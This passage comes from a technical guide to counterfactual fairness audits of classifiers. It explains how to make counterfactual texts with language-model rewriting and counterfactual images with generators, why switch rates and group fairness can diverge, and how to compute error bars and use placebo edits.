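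The introductions were rather stiff, along the lines of "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Few people open a conversation like that, and a model may respond to the odd wording itself. But all eight versions were odd in the same way, so this effect should largely cancel out when they are compared with one another. It would not have cancelled out if the researchers had compared them with questions that had no introduction.

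### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Some attributes are spread too widely through a text for swaps or templates to work. For example, the places mentioned in a letter, the writer's past jobs and the writer's use of English may all show that the writer is an immigrant. An auditor can ask a language model to rewrite such a letter as if the writer had been born in the country, and to change nothing else.

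The instruction given to the model that rewrites the texts determines what the audit measures. The result is closer to a direct effect if the model may change only the country of birth, and closer to a total effect if it may also change the work history. Auditors should publish the instruction with the result and read a sample of the rewritten texts.

Language models also make unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling, tidying formatting and smoothing out clumsy sentences. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that these changes can badly distort the estimate. They study reward models, which score answers during the training of language models, but their method works for any classifier that turns a text into a number.

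Suppose a lender's classifier reads letters from loan applicants and predicts whether they will repay. Its log-odds of repayment start at 0.2, and fall by 0.3 if the writer is an immigrant and by 0.8 if the letter contains spelling mistakes. An auditor takes a native-born applicant's letter that contains mistakes and has a language model rewrite it as an immigrant's. The language model also corrects the spelling. The auditor then has it rewrite the new letter to make the writer native-born again.

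| Version | Writer | Spelling mistakes | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Native-born | Yes | −0.6 | 0.354 |
| First rewrite | Immigrant | No | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| Second rewrite | Native-born | No | 0.2 | 0.550 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives a difference of +0.121, which wrongly suggests that the classifier favours immigrants. Neither rewrite contains the original's mistakes, so comparing the first with the second avoids their effect and gives −0.075. A perfect rewrite, which kept the mistakes, would have had a probability of 0.289. The correct difference for this letter is therefore −0.065, which has the same sign as the difference between the two rewrites and is nearly the same size.

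### When rewriting twice works

In general, let $r_1(x)$ be the text rewritten to have the attribute and $r_0(x)$ the text rewritten to lack it. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect for each text as

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if } a = 0: \quad & f(r_1(x)) - f(r_0(r_1(x))) \\
\text{if } a = 1: \quad & f(r_1(r_0(x))) - f(r_0(x))
\end{aligned}$$

and then average. They prove that the average is unbiased under two conditions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the score, so that correcting the spelling adds the same amount whoever the writer is.

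In the lending example, the second condition holds for log-odds but not for probabilities. The difference in log-odds between the two rewrites is exactly −0.3, the true effect, while the difference in probability is wrong by 0.010. Applying the correction to log-odds is therefore safer for a classifier that adds up evidence and then converts the sum to a probability.

The first condition is more likely to fail for protected attributes. Suppose the language model adds a sentence about hard work whenever it changes the writer to an immigrant, and removes it when changing the writer back. If that sentence raises the log-odds by 0.4, the two rewrites differ by $-0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1$, and the classifier again appears to favour immigrants. Rewriting twice cannot remove a stereotype that appears in only one of the two versions, so the auditor has to find it by reading both.

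A single rewrite sometimes gives the correct mean effect. If both groups are the same size and all the letters contain mistakes, the effect on log-odds appears to be +0.5 for native-born applicants and −1.1 for immigrants, and the signed mean is −0.3, which is correct. But if only the immigrants' letters contain mistakes, the effects appear to be −0.3 and −1.1, and the signed mean is −0.7. The bias in the signed mean depends on how the features the rewriter alters are distributed between the groups.

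Reber and colleagues created this situation deliberately by adding spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect should be about zero. One review with mistakes scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for this review, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the whole set, the estimate from one rewrite became more negative as the researchers added more mistakes, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

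They also tested whether a sentiment classifier, which estimates whether a review is positive, relied on review length. They drew a series of samples of 9,374 reviews, with longer reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple difference between long and short reviews changed greatly across the samples. The estimates from one and two rewrites both stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

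The proof covers only averages of signed differences, and the correction can fail for the mean absolute difference and the switch rate. Incidental changes that vary from one rewrite to the next still inflate the mean absolute difference. An auditor can estimate this inflation by producing the second rewrite twice, independently, and comparing the classifier's predictions on the two versions. Both versions have the same value of the attribute, so any difference between the predictions comes from the rewriter. If the mean absolute difference between these versions is 0.04, a mean absolute difference of 0.05 between the first and second rewrites is little evidence that the classifier relies on the attribute.

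## Making counterfactual images

An image has no single entry for sex or colour, so to change either, an auditor may have to alter thousands of pixels that also show the lighting and the rest of the scene. If a program drew the image, the auditor can run it again with one setting changed. For a photograph, the auditor needs a generator, which is a model that produces images. Anything else the generator changes can also affect the classifier's prediction.

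### Images that an auditor can edit exactly

Recolouring a bar leaves its position, width and direction unchanged, so Goyal and colleagues could measure the effect of colour exactly. The network they trained on bars whose colour matched their direction in 90% of cases did not use colour. When they raised this share to 99%, the network did use colour, and the causal concept effect was 0.58. TCAV, the method based on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0 for both networks.

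A correlation in the training data therefore allows a network to rely on colour, but does not show that it does. In the 90% training set, one bar in ten contradicted the colour rule, compared with only one in a hundred in the 99% set. One in ten was apparently enough for the network to learn to use direction alone. An auditor using only TCAV could not have told the two networks apart.

How far a classifier relies on an attribute also depends on how hard the task is without it. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, always the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of rooms. They chose bathrooms and showers because classifiers often confuse them. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, adding it changed the predicted probability by 0.694. The classifiers learned to ignore the object when the room types were easier to tell apart.

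Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect for a particular way of producing images. The effect of "car" could therefore differ between simply pasting a car onto a photograph of a street and the far more complex natural process that puts cars in streets. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, an assumption that fails if two concepts exclude each other.

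### Estimating the effect with an autoencoder

For images that nobody can edit exactly, Goyal and colleagues made counterfactuals with a conditional autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier.

1. An encoder receives the image, its class label and the value of the attribute, and compresses them into a code.
2. The auditor switches the attribute and keeps the code and the label.
3. A decoder builds a new image from the code, the label and the new value.
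4. The classifier scores the original and the new image, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

A second version does not use the encoder. It draws a code at random, decodes it once with each value of the attribute, and compares the two generated images. This version can be used to estimate an average effect, but not to audit a particular photograph.

The measured effects could be checked against the true effects for the images of bars and rooms. The second column gives the share of images in each class that had the attribute (red bars, or rooms with the object).

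| Images | Share with the attribute | True effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from encoded images | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
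| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

Estimates from random codes were within about 0.05 of the true effect. Estimates from encoded images were often about half the true effect, and in one case a tenth of it. The code may still have contained traces of the old colour, so that the decoder did not fully change it. This version also compares a real image with a generated one, and the classifier may respond to the difference in quality. However, encoded images worked well on coloured handwritten digits. Where the colours were most strongly correlated with the digits, the estimate was 0.099 and the true effect was 0.094, while the group gap was 0.154.

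The true effect is not known for photographs of faces. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond. The estimated effect of hair colour was 0.513 with their encoded images and 0.523 with images from StarGAN, an established face editor. This agreement is weaker evidence than the results for bars, because both generators could make the same mistake.

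An auditor can detect a generator that is too weak by using it to change an image's class. Changing a 3 into a 7, for example, should change the classifier's prediction a great deal. Goyal and colleagues measured an average change of 0.152 for such edits. The maximum was 0.2, because they averaged over ten classes and at most two of the probabilities can change by 1. They also ran a placebo edit, which should have no effect. They warn that an estimate can pass both tests and still be wrong.

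### Adding a causal graph over the attributes

Changing a face from young to old should usually turn some of the hair grey, but an autoencoder that switches one attribute and fixes the others will not do this. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, added a causal graph that says which attributes affect which. Their method, ImageCFGen, encodes the image $x$ with its attributes $a$, uses the graph to work out the full set of counterfactual attributes $a_c$, and then generates an image from the code and $a_c$:

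$$x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c), \qquad x_r = G(E(x, a), a)$$

The second image, $x_r$, is a reconstruction of the photograph with its original attributes. Dash and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs for $x_c$ and $x_r$, rather than for $x_c$ and the photograph. The generator produces both $x_c$ and $x_r$, so many of its errors cancel in the comparison, much as they do when an auditor rewrites a text twice.

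One test of the method used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes were also brighter. It compared the thickness or brightness requested with what the generated digit actually had. The median error was 0.41 for thickness (typical targets were 1, 3 and 5) and 10.7 for brightness (targets included 68 and 224). An earlier method, DeepSCM, was more accurate for thickness, with an error of 0.25, but less accurate for brightness, with an error of 12.5.

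They then audited a classifier that predicts whether annotators labelled a celebrity "attractive". The table shows how often its decision changed, and the net change, which is the share of images that switched to "attractive" minus the share that switched away.

| Edit | Decisions that changed | Changes towards "attractive" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +1.8 points |
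| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +15.8 points |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +4.1 points |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +16.4 points |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −2.0 points |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +7.3 points |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | +0.5 points |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.1 points |

Adding pale skin to a hair colour change raised the net change by 9 to 14 points. (According to the paper's text, most decisions for blond hair and pale skin switched away from "attractive", but its figure for the net change is positive.) Brightening the whole image changed even more decisions, but about equally in both directions, so the result for pale skin is probably not just a response to lighter pixels.

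Dash and colleagues also argue that a classifier with a net change of zero is counterfactually fair, but switches in opposite directions can cancel out here too. Changing the fringe produced a net change of half a point but switched the decision for more than one face in ten.

### Editing photographs with diffusion models

ImageCFGen's reconstructions kept features such as hair colour and smiles but were visibly imperfect, and its developers called it a prototype that was unsuitable for deployment. Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model can follow the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. First, the model runs backwards, turning the photograph into noise from which it could rebuild the photograph.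 This noise serves as the background factors. The auditor then changes the attribute, along with anything it affects in the causal graph. Finally, the model removes the noise again, using the new attribute values. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies ImageCFGen's idea to large text-to-image models by giving them attributes that a causal model has already updated.

Many image-editing models now need only a written instruction. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with eight photographs for each of six occupations, such as nurse and chief executive. They used Gemini 3 Pro Image, a commercial model from Google, to edit the face in each photograph, making one version for each combination of five races and two genders. The instructions were to keep the clothing, pose, lighting and background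 the same. This gave 480 images, and the intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9% of them. All ten versions of each photograph were edited, so comparisons between them do not involve an untouched photograph.

The researchers showed the images to five models that accept both pictures and text. When made to choose between two versions of the same photograph, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person a user would feel more comfortable approaching. They rarely chose Black women as the higher earners. A single figure for "reliance on gender" would not show that the gender the models favored depended on the question.

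Chen and colleagues also gave one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older set of ordinary photographs in which clothes and settings varied along with the people. For each group, they measured how much the distribution of the model's salary estimates differed from the distribution for everyone. On their scale, the difference for Black people was 19.4 with ordinary photographs and 3.9 with edited ones. For education estimates, it was smaller with ordinary photographs (2.5) than with edited ones (4.9). Uncontrolled backgrounds can therefore hide a response to the face as well as exaggerate one. However, the two sets also show different people, which may explain part of the difference.

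Even realistic edits are hard to verify. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* that there is no observable truth to compare an edit with, since nobody can photograph the counterfactual person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have altered apparent age, expression, hair or collars, and describe their results as disparities under one editing procedure. But they found similar patterns in multiple-choice answers with other editors, which makes it less likely that the patterns are an artifact of one editor.

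### When the generator changes other features too

A generator learns what an attribute looks like from its training images, so if the attribute usually appears with something else, the generator may learn to change both. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from ACE, an earlier editing method. When ACE made young women look older, it gave some of them dark patches on the chin, because older men in the data were more likely to have beards.

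The difference in predictions then includes the classifier's response to the extra change. Suppose a classifier detects blond hair. Other things being equal, it gives men a probability 0.02 lower than women, and people with long hair a probability 0.10 higher than people with short hair. An auditor uses a generator to turn women into men, and in 70% of the images it also shortens their hair. The measured effect is

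$$-0.02 - 0.7 \times 0.10 = -0.09$$

This is more than four times the classifier's response to sex alone. The error can also hide a response. If the classifier gave men 0.07 more instead of 0.02 less, the auditor would measure zero.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, argue that generating counterfactual images becomes harder as confounding increases. They consider attributes that do not affect each other, so that any association between them comes from a confounder. In that case, they show, the amount of confounding between attributes $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ equals

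$$2 \times I(Z_i; Z_j)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. An auditor can calculate this from the attribute labels before training a generator. The paper describes the result as proportional to the correlation, but it rises faster than that. For the bars, going from a 60–40 split to a 90–10 split multiplies the correlation by 4 and the mutual information by about 18.

Reddy and colleagues used generated images as extra training data for classifiers. In one set of digits, the colours of the digit and the background matched the label in 95% of the training images but were unrelated to it in the test images. An ordinary classifier got 43% of the test images right. Accuracy was 42% after adding images from a conditional autoencoder and 31% after adding images from a conditional GAN, both standard generators. With images from Reddy and colleagues' own generator, it was 92%.

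The generator learns to change one attribute by comparing two sets of images that differ in that attribute but share the same value of the other. For example, it could learn to change hair colour by comparing blond women with women who are not blond, and then apply the same change to men. In the face data, only about 4% of men were blond. Adding 10,000 generated images of blond men to the training data raised a classifier's accuracy on real blond men from 71% to 80%.

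These results are about training rather than measuring reliance, but a generator that cannot separate colour from digit would probably cause problems in an audit too. The risk depends on the images. Goyal and colleagues' decoder estimated the effect of colour almost perfectly when 99% of the bars followed the colour rule, perhaps because bars are easy to draw.

Diffusion models can change other attributes even when the attributes are unrelated. They often use guidance, a setting that makes the result match its description more strongly. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove both with the description $c$ and without it, and combines the two predictions:

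$$\epsilon = (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{without}} + \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{with } c}$$

When $\omega$ is above 1, the model exaggerates everything in the description, including attributes that the auditor meant to leave alone. Xia and colleagues found that editing an image to make a person smile could also make them look older and add glasses. They propose a separate weight for the attributes that should change. When they edited the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised a classifier's score for detecting the other attributes by 10.7 points on a standard accuracy measure. Separate weights reduced the increase to 0.6 points. An auditor who cannot set separate weights could regenerate the original image with the same guidance and compare the edited image with that version, so that both exaggerate the unchanged attributes.

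### Can a classifier pass the counterfactual test and still treat groups differently?

If the attribute is exogenous, a counterfactually fair classifier must satisfy demographic parity, a measure of group fairness. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used photographs of faces to test whether counterfactual fairness also brings group fairness as measured by equalized odds. They edited test images from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion-based editor, using the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman".

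This produced 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five people judged each pair against a list of features, including facial hair, jawline and hairline, and checked that the rest of the face had stayed the same. The researchers kept a pair only if at least three of the five approved it, which left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other people then checked these pairs. Sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8%.

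Filtering made the edits more reliable but also changed the mix of faces in the test. In CelebA, 80% of the edits that started with a man failed, compared with 57% of those that started with a woman. About two thirds of the remaining pairs therefore began with a woman. The classifiers' task was to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW, so a few of the recorded switches may be correct responses to edits that also changed the hair or smile.

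Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of network in several ways. One method added edited images to the training data. Another, counterfactual pairing, penalised the network for giving different outputs to an image and its edited version. A third, MFD, made the network's internal features more similar for men and women. The table gives the switch rate on the edited pairs and, for the original test images, the largest gap in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label.

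| Training method | Blond hair: switch rate | Blond hair: largest gap | Smiling: switch rate | Smiling: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited images added | 4.7% | 44.7 points | 12.2% | 7.9 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| MFD | 4.6% | 19.0 points | 16.1% | 2.2 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

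Counterfactual pairing cut the switch rate for blond hair by three quarters but did not reduce the gap between men and women. The gap grew by 3.9 points, and the researchers say that pairing made it worse. But the increase is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training, 5.6 points, so it is safer to conclude only that the gap did not improve. For smiles, MFD removed most of the gap but left the switch rate nearly as high as before.

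Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length. Earlier work, including *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, linked counterfactual fairness to group fairness under conditions that may be reasonable for tables of personal data. In a photograph, however, "sex" means visible features such as a beard or a jawline. These correlate with hair length but do not cause it, so a correct edit leaves hair length unchanged. A classifier can then give the same answer for both images in every edited pair and still treat men and women differently because their hair tends to differ in length.

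Suppose a classifier correctly recognises blond hair 90% of the time when it is long and 40% of the time when it is short, whatever the person's sex. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the recognition rates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{women:} \quad & 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80 \\
\text{men:} \quad & 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.45
\end{aligned}$$

The gap is 35 points, although changing a person's sex and keeping their hair the same would not affect the prediction. Jung and colleagues prove a general limit. Let $x_Y$ be the part of the image that shows the true label $Y$, and $x_G$ the part that shows the correlated attribute, here hair length. For a counterfactually fair classifier, the gap in the rate of any prediction $y'$ among people with true label $y$ is at most

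$$\sum_{x_Y} P(x_Y \mid y)\, \max_{x_G,\, x_G'} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, x_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, x_G') \right|$$

In the example, this limit is 50 points. The actual gap is smaller because some men have long hair and some women have short hair. If the classifier ignored hair length, the limit and the gap would both be zero.

An auditor who considers hair length an effect of sex, for example through social norms, would want the edit to change hair length too. The switch rate would then reflect the classifier's reliance on hair. The conflict between the two measures therefore depends partly on what the auditor decides to hold fixed.

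To test the explanation, the researchers painted rough strokes on 160 faces and had another diffusion-based editor lengthen or shorten the hair to match. Changing hair length switched 15.3% of the decisions after ordinary training and 20.4% after counterfactual pairing. They suggest that a network trained to ignore one easy cue relies more on another. The difference is only about eight faces, but an experiment with artificial cues also supports their suggestion. They added visual noise, the "sensitive" attribute, to some photographs of objects and altered the contrast of others. As the correlation between noise and contrast strengthened, the gap under counterfactual pairing widened, while the switch rate for noise stayed low.

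The last method in the table, counterfactual knowledge distillation, tries to reduce reliance on both cues. The researchers run each image and its edited version through an ordinary network, the teacher, and average the two outputs. They then train a second network to match that average for both versions. The teacher relies less on hair length than a network trained by counterfactual pairing, and the second network learns to do the same. For blond hair, the gap fell to 13.2 points, and changing hair length switched 10.9% of decisions. With a network trained by counterfactual pairing as the teacher, the gap was 34.5 points.

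## Estimating the measure on test data, with error bars

Jung and colleagues measured a switch rate of 2.5% for blond hair after counterfactual pairing, using only 230 pairs of edited faces. That is about six switches, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 6%. An auditor needs to report this uncertainty and look for errors that the edits introduce.

### The procedure

1. Hold out test records that played no part in training the classifier and that resemble the people it will score.
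2. Freeze the classifier, its decision threshold and the counterfactual generator. Choose the measures and the rules for excluding records before looking at any predictions.
3. Make a counterfactual version of each record. If the editing process can alter other details, also make a placebo version, which goes through the same process but keeps the attribute as it was.
4. Check the edits and count the failures.
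5. Score every version with the same settings.
6. Calculate the prediction differences and summarise them with the signed mean, the mean absolute difference and the switch rate.
7. Resample the pairs to get confidence intervals.
8. Report the results with everything another team would need to repeat the audit.

### Choosing the test records

Using training records instead of test data can make the measured reliance too large or too small. Suppose a classifier has memorised that one applicant repaid a loan, and gives that applicant's record a repayment probability of 0.99. Changing the attribute produces a record that was not in the training data, and the probability falls to 0.80. Some of that fall may come from losing the exact match, and changing an irrelevant entry might have had a similar effect. Training can also push probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that changing the attribute hardly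 moves them, although it would move the prediction for a new applicant.

The generator that makes the counterfactuals should not be fitted to the test records, because it could then reproduce a chance difference between two groups as if it were an effect of the attribute. Valério and colleagues fitted their causal models to training records and made counterfactuals only for test records.

Even with new records, the result depends on the mix of people in the test data. Suppose changing an attribute moves the prediction by 0.12 for applicants with a short credit history and by 0.01 for everyone else. If half the test records have short histories, the mean absolute difference is 0.065. If only 10% of the lender's actual applicants have short histories, the figure for those applicants as a whole is 0.021. The auditor can correct the estimate by weighting each group's average by its share of actual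 applicants.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. Error bars measure the uncertainty about that population, so they don't show whether the sample came from the wrong one.

### Standard errors for pairs

Let $t_i = s_i d_i$ be the prediction difference for record $i$, with its sign adjusted so that it always describes a change from $A=0$ to $A=1$. The standard error of the signed mean is

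$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}(t)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 over 400 records, the standard error is $0.10/20 = 0.005$. A signed mean of 0.030 then has a 95% confidence interval of $0.030 \pm 1.96 \times 0.005$, or 0.020 to 0.040. For the mean absolute difference, the auditor uses the standard deviation of $|d_i|$ instead.

It would be a mistake to treat the two sets of predictions as separate samples. If the predictions for $A=0$ and for $A=1$ each have a standard deviation of 0.25, that method gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25^2/400 + 0.25^2/400} = 0.018$, more than three times too large. Miller gives the reason for the case of two models that answer the same questions. The variance of a difference is

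$$\operatorname{Var}(p') + \operatorname{Var}(p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p, p')$$

A person with a high predicted risk usually still has one after the edit, so the covariance is large and most of the variation between people cancels. Without pairing, the auditor would need 5,000 records in each set to reduce the standard error to 0.005.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation, and also works for summaries with no simple formula, such as the median.

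1. Draw 400 pairs at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate each summary from the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling has to keep each factual record with its counterfactual. Anderson and colleagues did this with 1,000 resamples. They also used each resample for both the original and the adjusted classifier, which makes the estimated change between the two more precise.

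Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many records. It can also give a misleading interval. If none of 400 decisions switches, every resample has a switch rate of zero, so the interval is 0 to 0. The true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which would produce no switches in 400 records about 5% of the time.

### Records that belong together

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, and the standard error can be much too small if they are not. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages.

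Audits have the same problem when several records come from one person or one template. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 20 templates, each filled with 20 names, and differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean increases by a factor of $1 + (20-1) \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the standard error is 0.013 instead of 0.005. The interval for a signed mean of 0.030 widens to between 0.005 and 0.055.

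The remedy is to resample whole groups, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does when comparing language models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of each question and resampled the questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. An auditor should resample

- people, if the data include several records for one person, such as repeated hospital visits;
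- templates, if each template produces many prompts, and names as well if the same names appear in every template;
- generator runs, if training the generator again could change the result.

Suppose an auditor trains an image generator five times and edits the same 400 photographs with each version. The signed means are 0.030, 0.045, 0.038, 0.052 and 0.035. They average 0.040 and have a standard deviation of 0.0086, so the generator contributes a standard error of $0.0086/\sqrt{5} = 0.0039$. Combining this with the standard error of 0.005 from the choice of photographs gives a total of $\sqrt{0.0039^2 + 0.005^2} = 0.0063$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, which can't be estimated at all from a single run. The total excludes uncertainty about the causal graph, which the auditor has to estimate by repeating the audit with other plausible graphs.

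### How noisy edits inflate the mean absolute difference

Suppose an attribute has no effect on any prediction, but each edit also alters a few irrelevant details. These alterations add a random error $e$ to the prediction difference. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the signed mean is still zero on average. The expected mean absolute difference is

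$$\mathbb{E}|e| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{e}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) de = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, this is $0.05 \times 0.798$, or about 0.04. The auditor would report that the attribute moves predictions by 4 percentage points when it has no effect. A larger test set would narrow the error bars without correcting this error. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 0.037 to 0.043.

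The inflation shrinks as the true effect grows. The table assumes that the noise and the size of the true effect are the same for every record.

| True effect | Expected mean absolute difference | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

Measuring the noise with placebo edits and subtracting it is therefore wrong. In the middle row, that would give $0.058 - 0.040 = 0.018$, far below the true 0.05. Subtracting mean squared differences does work if the errors are unrelated to the effects. The mean squared difference in that row is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0050$. Subtracting the placebo's 0.0025 leaves 0.0025, whose square root is the true effect, 0.05.

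The auditor can also reduce the noise by averaging the predictions for several counterfactuals of each record before taking the absolute value. Averaging four independent versions would halve the standard deviation of the noise and reduce the false effect from 0.04 to 0.02. Rewriting twice can remove an error that every version shares, such as a language model's spelling corrections, but averaging does not.

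Reporting the signed mean with the mean absolute difference also helps, because errors that average zero do not bias the signed mean. A mean absolute difference of 0.04 with a signed mean near zero could come from noise or from real effects in opposite directions. Placebo edits help distinguish the two.

### Placebo edits

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model relied heavily on gender.

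A placebo should change about as much of the text as the real edit does. Yang and colleagues asked a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether patients could manage their condition at home. The share of its answers that switched rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a two-word gender edit with a thorough paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of the gender edit.

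Repeating the prompt unchanged is not an adequate baseline. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit had a larger effect than random variation between answers, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. This weakens the conclusion in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that switch rates above those for repeated prompts are due to systematic unfairness. Replacing a staff member's name with another from the same ethnic group would have been a better baseline.

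Yang and colleagues also tried Tamkin and colleagues' templates on two Llama models. Describing the person as Black changed the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00, but none of 14 demographic comparisons showed an effect significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. The lack of significant results is weak evidence that the models ignore race, because the test used only 70 scenarios, and testing 14 comparisons together meant each needed stronger evidence to count as significant. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge makes a real effect harder to detect.

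A signed measure can detect a small but consistent effect. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 biographies as describing professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a clearly significant shift.

The right placebo depends on how the auditor makes the counterfactuals. For an image generator, it can be the photograph rebuilt with its original attributes. For a language model that revises table records, it can be a record revised with race kept the same, a comparison that Anderson and colleagues did not include. Changing one column by hand adds no random noise, so it needs no placebo for this purpose.

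### Checking the edits and counting the failures

The auditor should check that the attribute changed and that other features stayed the same, or changed only as the causal model requires. The people or software doing the checking should not see the classifier's predictions, which could influence their judgement. If 10% of the edits leave the attribute as it was, a true signed mean of 0.040 will appear as 0.036. Comparing averages, such as mean text length or mean apparent age, before and after editing can reveal unwanted changes too small to notice in single records.

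It also helps to include a question with a known answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked two models, "Is this patient male?" One model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the other in 96%. They then raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. The effect was not significant on four of their five measures and was borderline on the fifth.

Discarding failed edits can bias the result, because the records that are hard to edit may also be the ones where the attribute matters most. In the audit of customer calls, the automatic filter rejected far more edits for ethnicity and religion than for any other attribute. The researchers retried failed edits up to three times before leaving them out. Human checkers then confirmed that at least 98% of the remaining transcripts had kept their meaning. This is good evidence about the quality of the edits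 that passed, but it doesn't show whether leaving out the other calls biased the result.

Suppose edits fail for 320 of 1,000 records, and the signed mean for the other 680 is 0.020. If the mean for the 320 could be anything from 0 to 0.10, the overall mean is between 0.014 and 0.046. When many edits fail, an auditor should report such a range and compare the records whose edits failed with the others on features such as age and factual prediction.

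### Classifiers that give random answers

For a language model whose answers vary, suppose the auditor averages $K$ answers to each version. Adapting Miller's formula to pairs, the variance of the signed mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{records}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{records}}^2$ is the variance of the true difference between records, and $\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2$ is the variance that randomness adds to the difference between two single answers.

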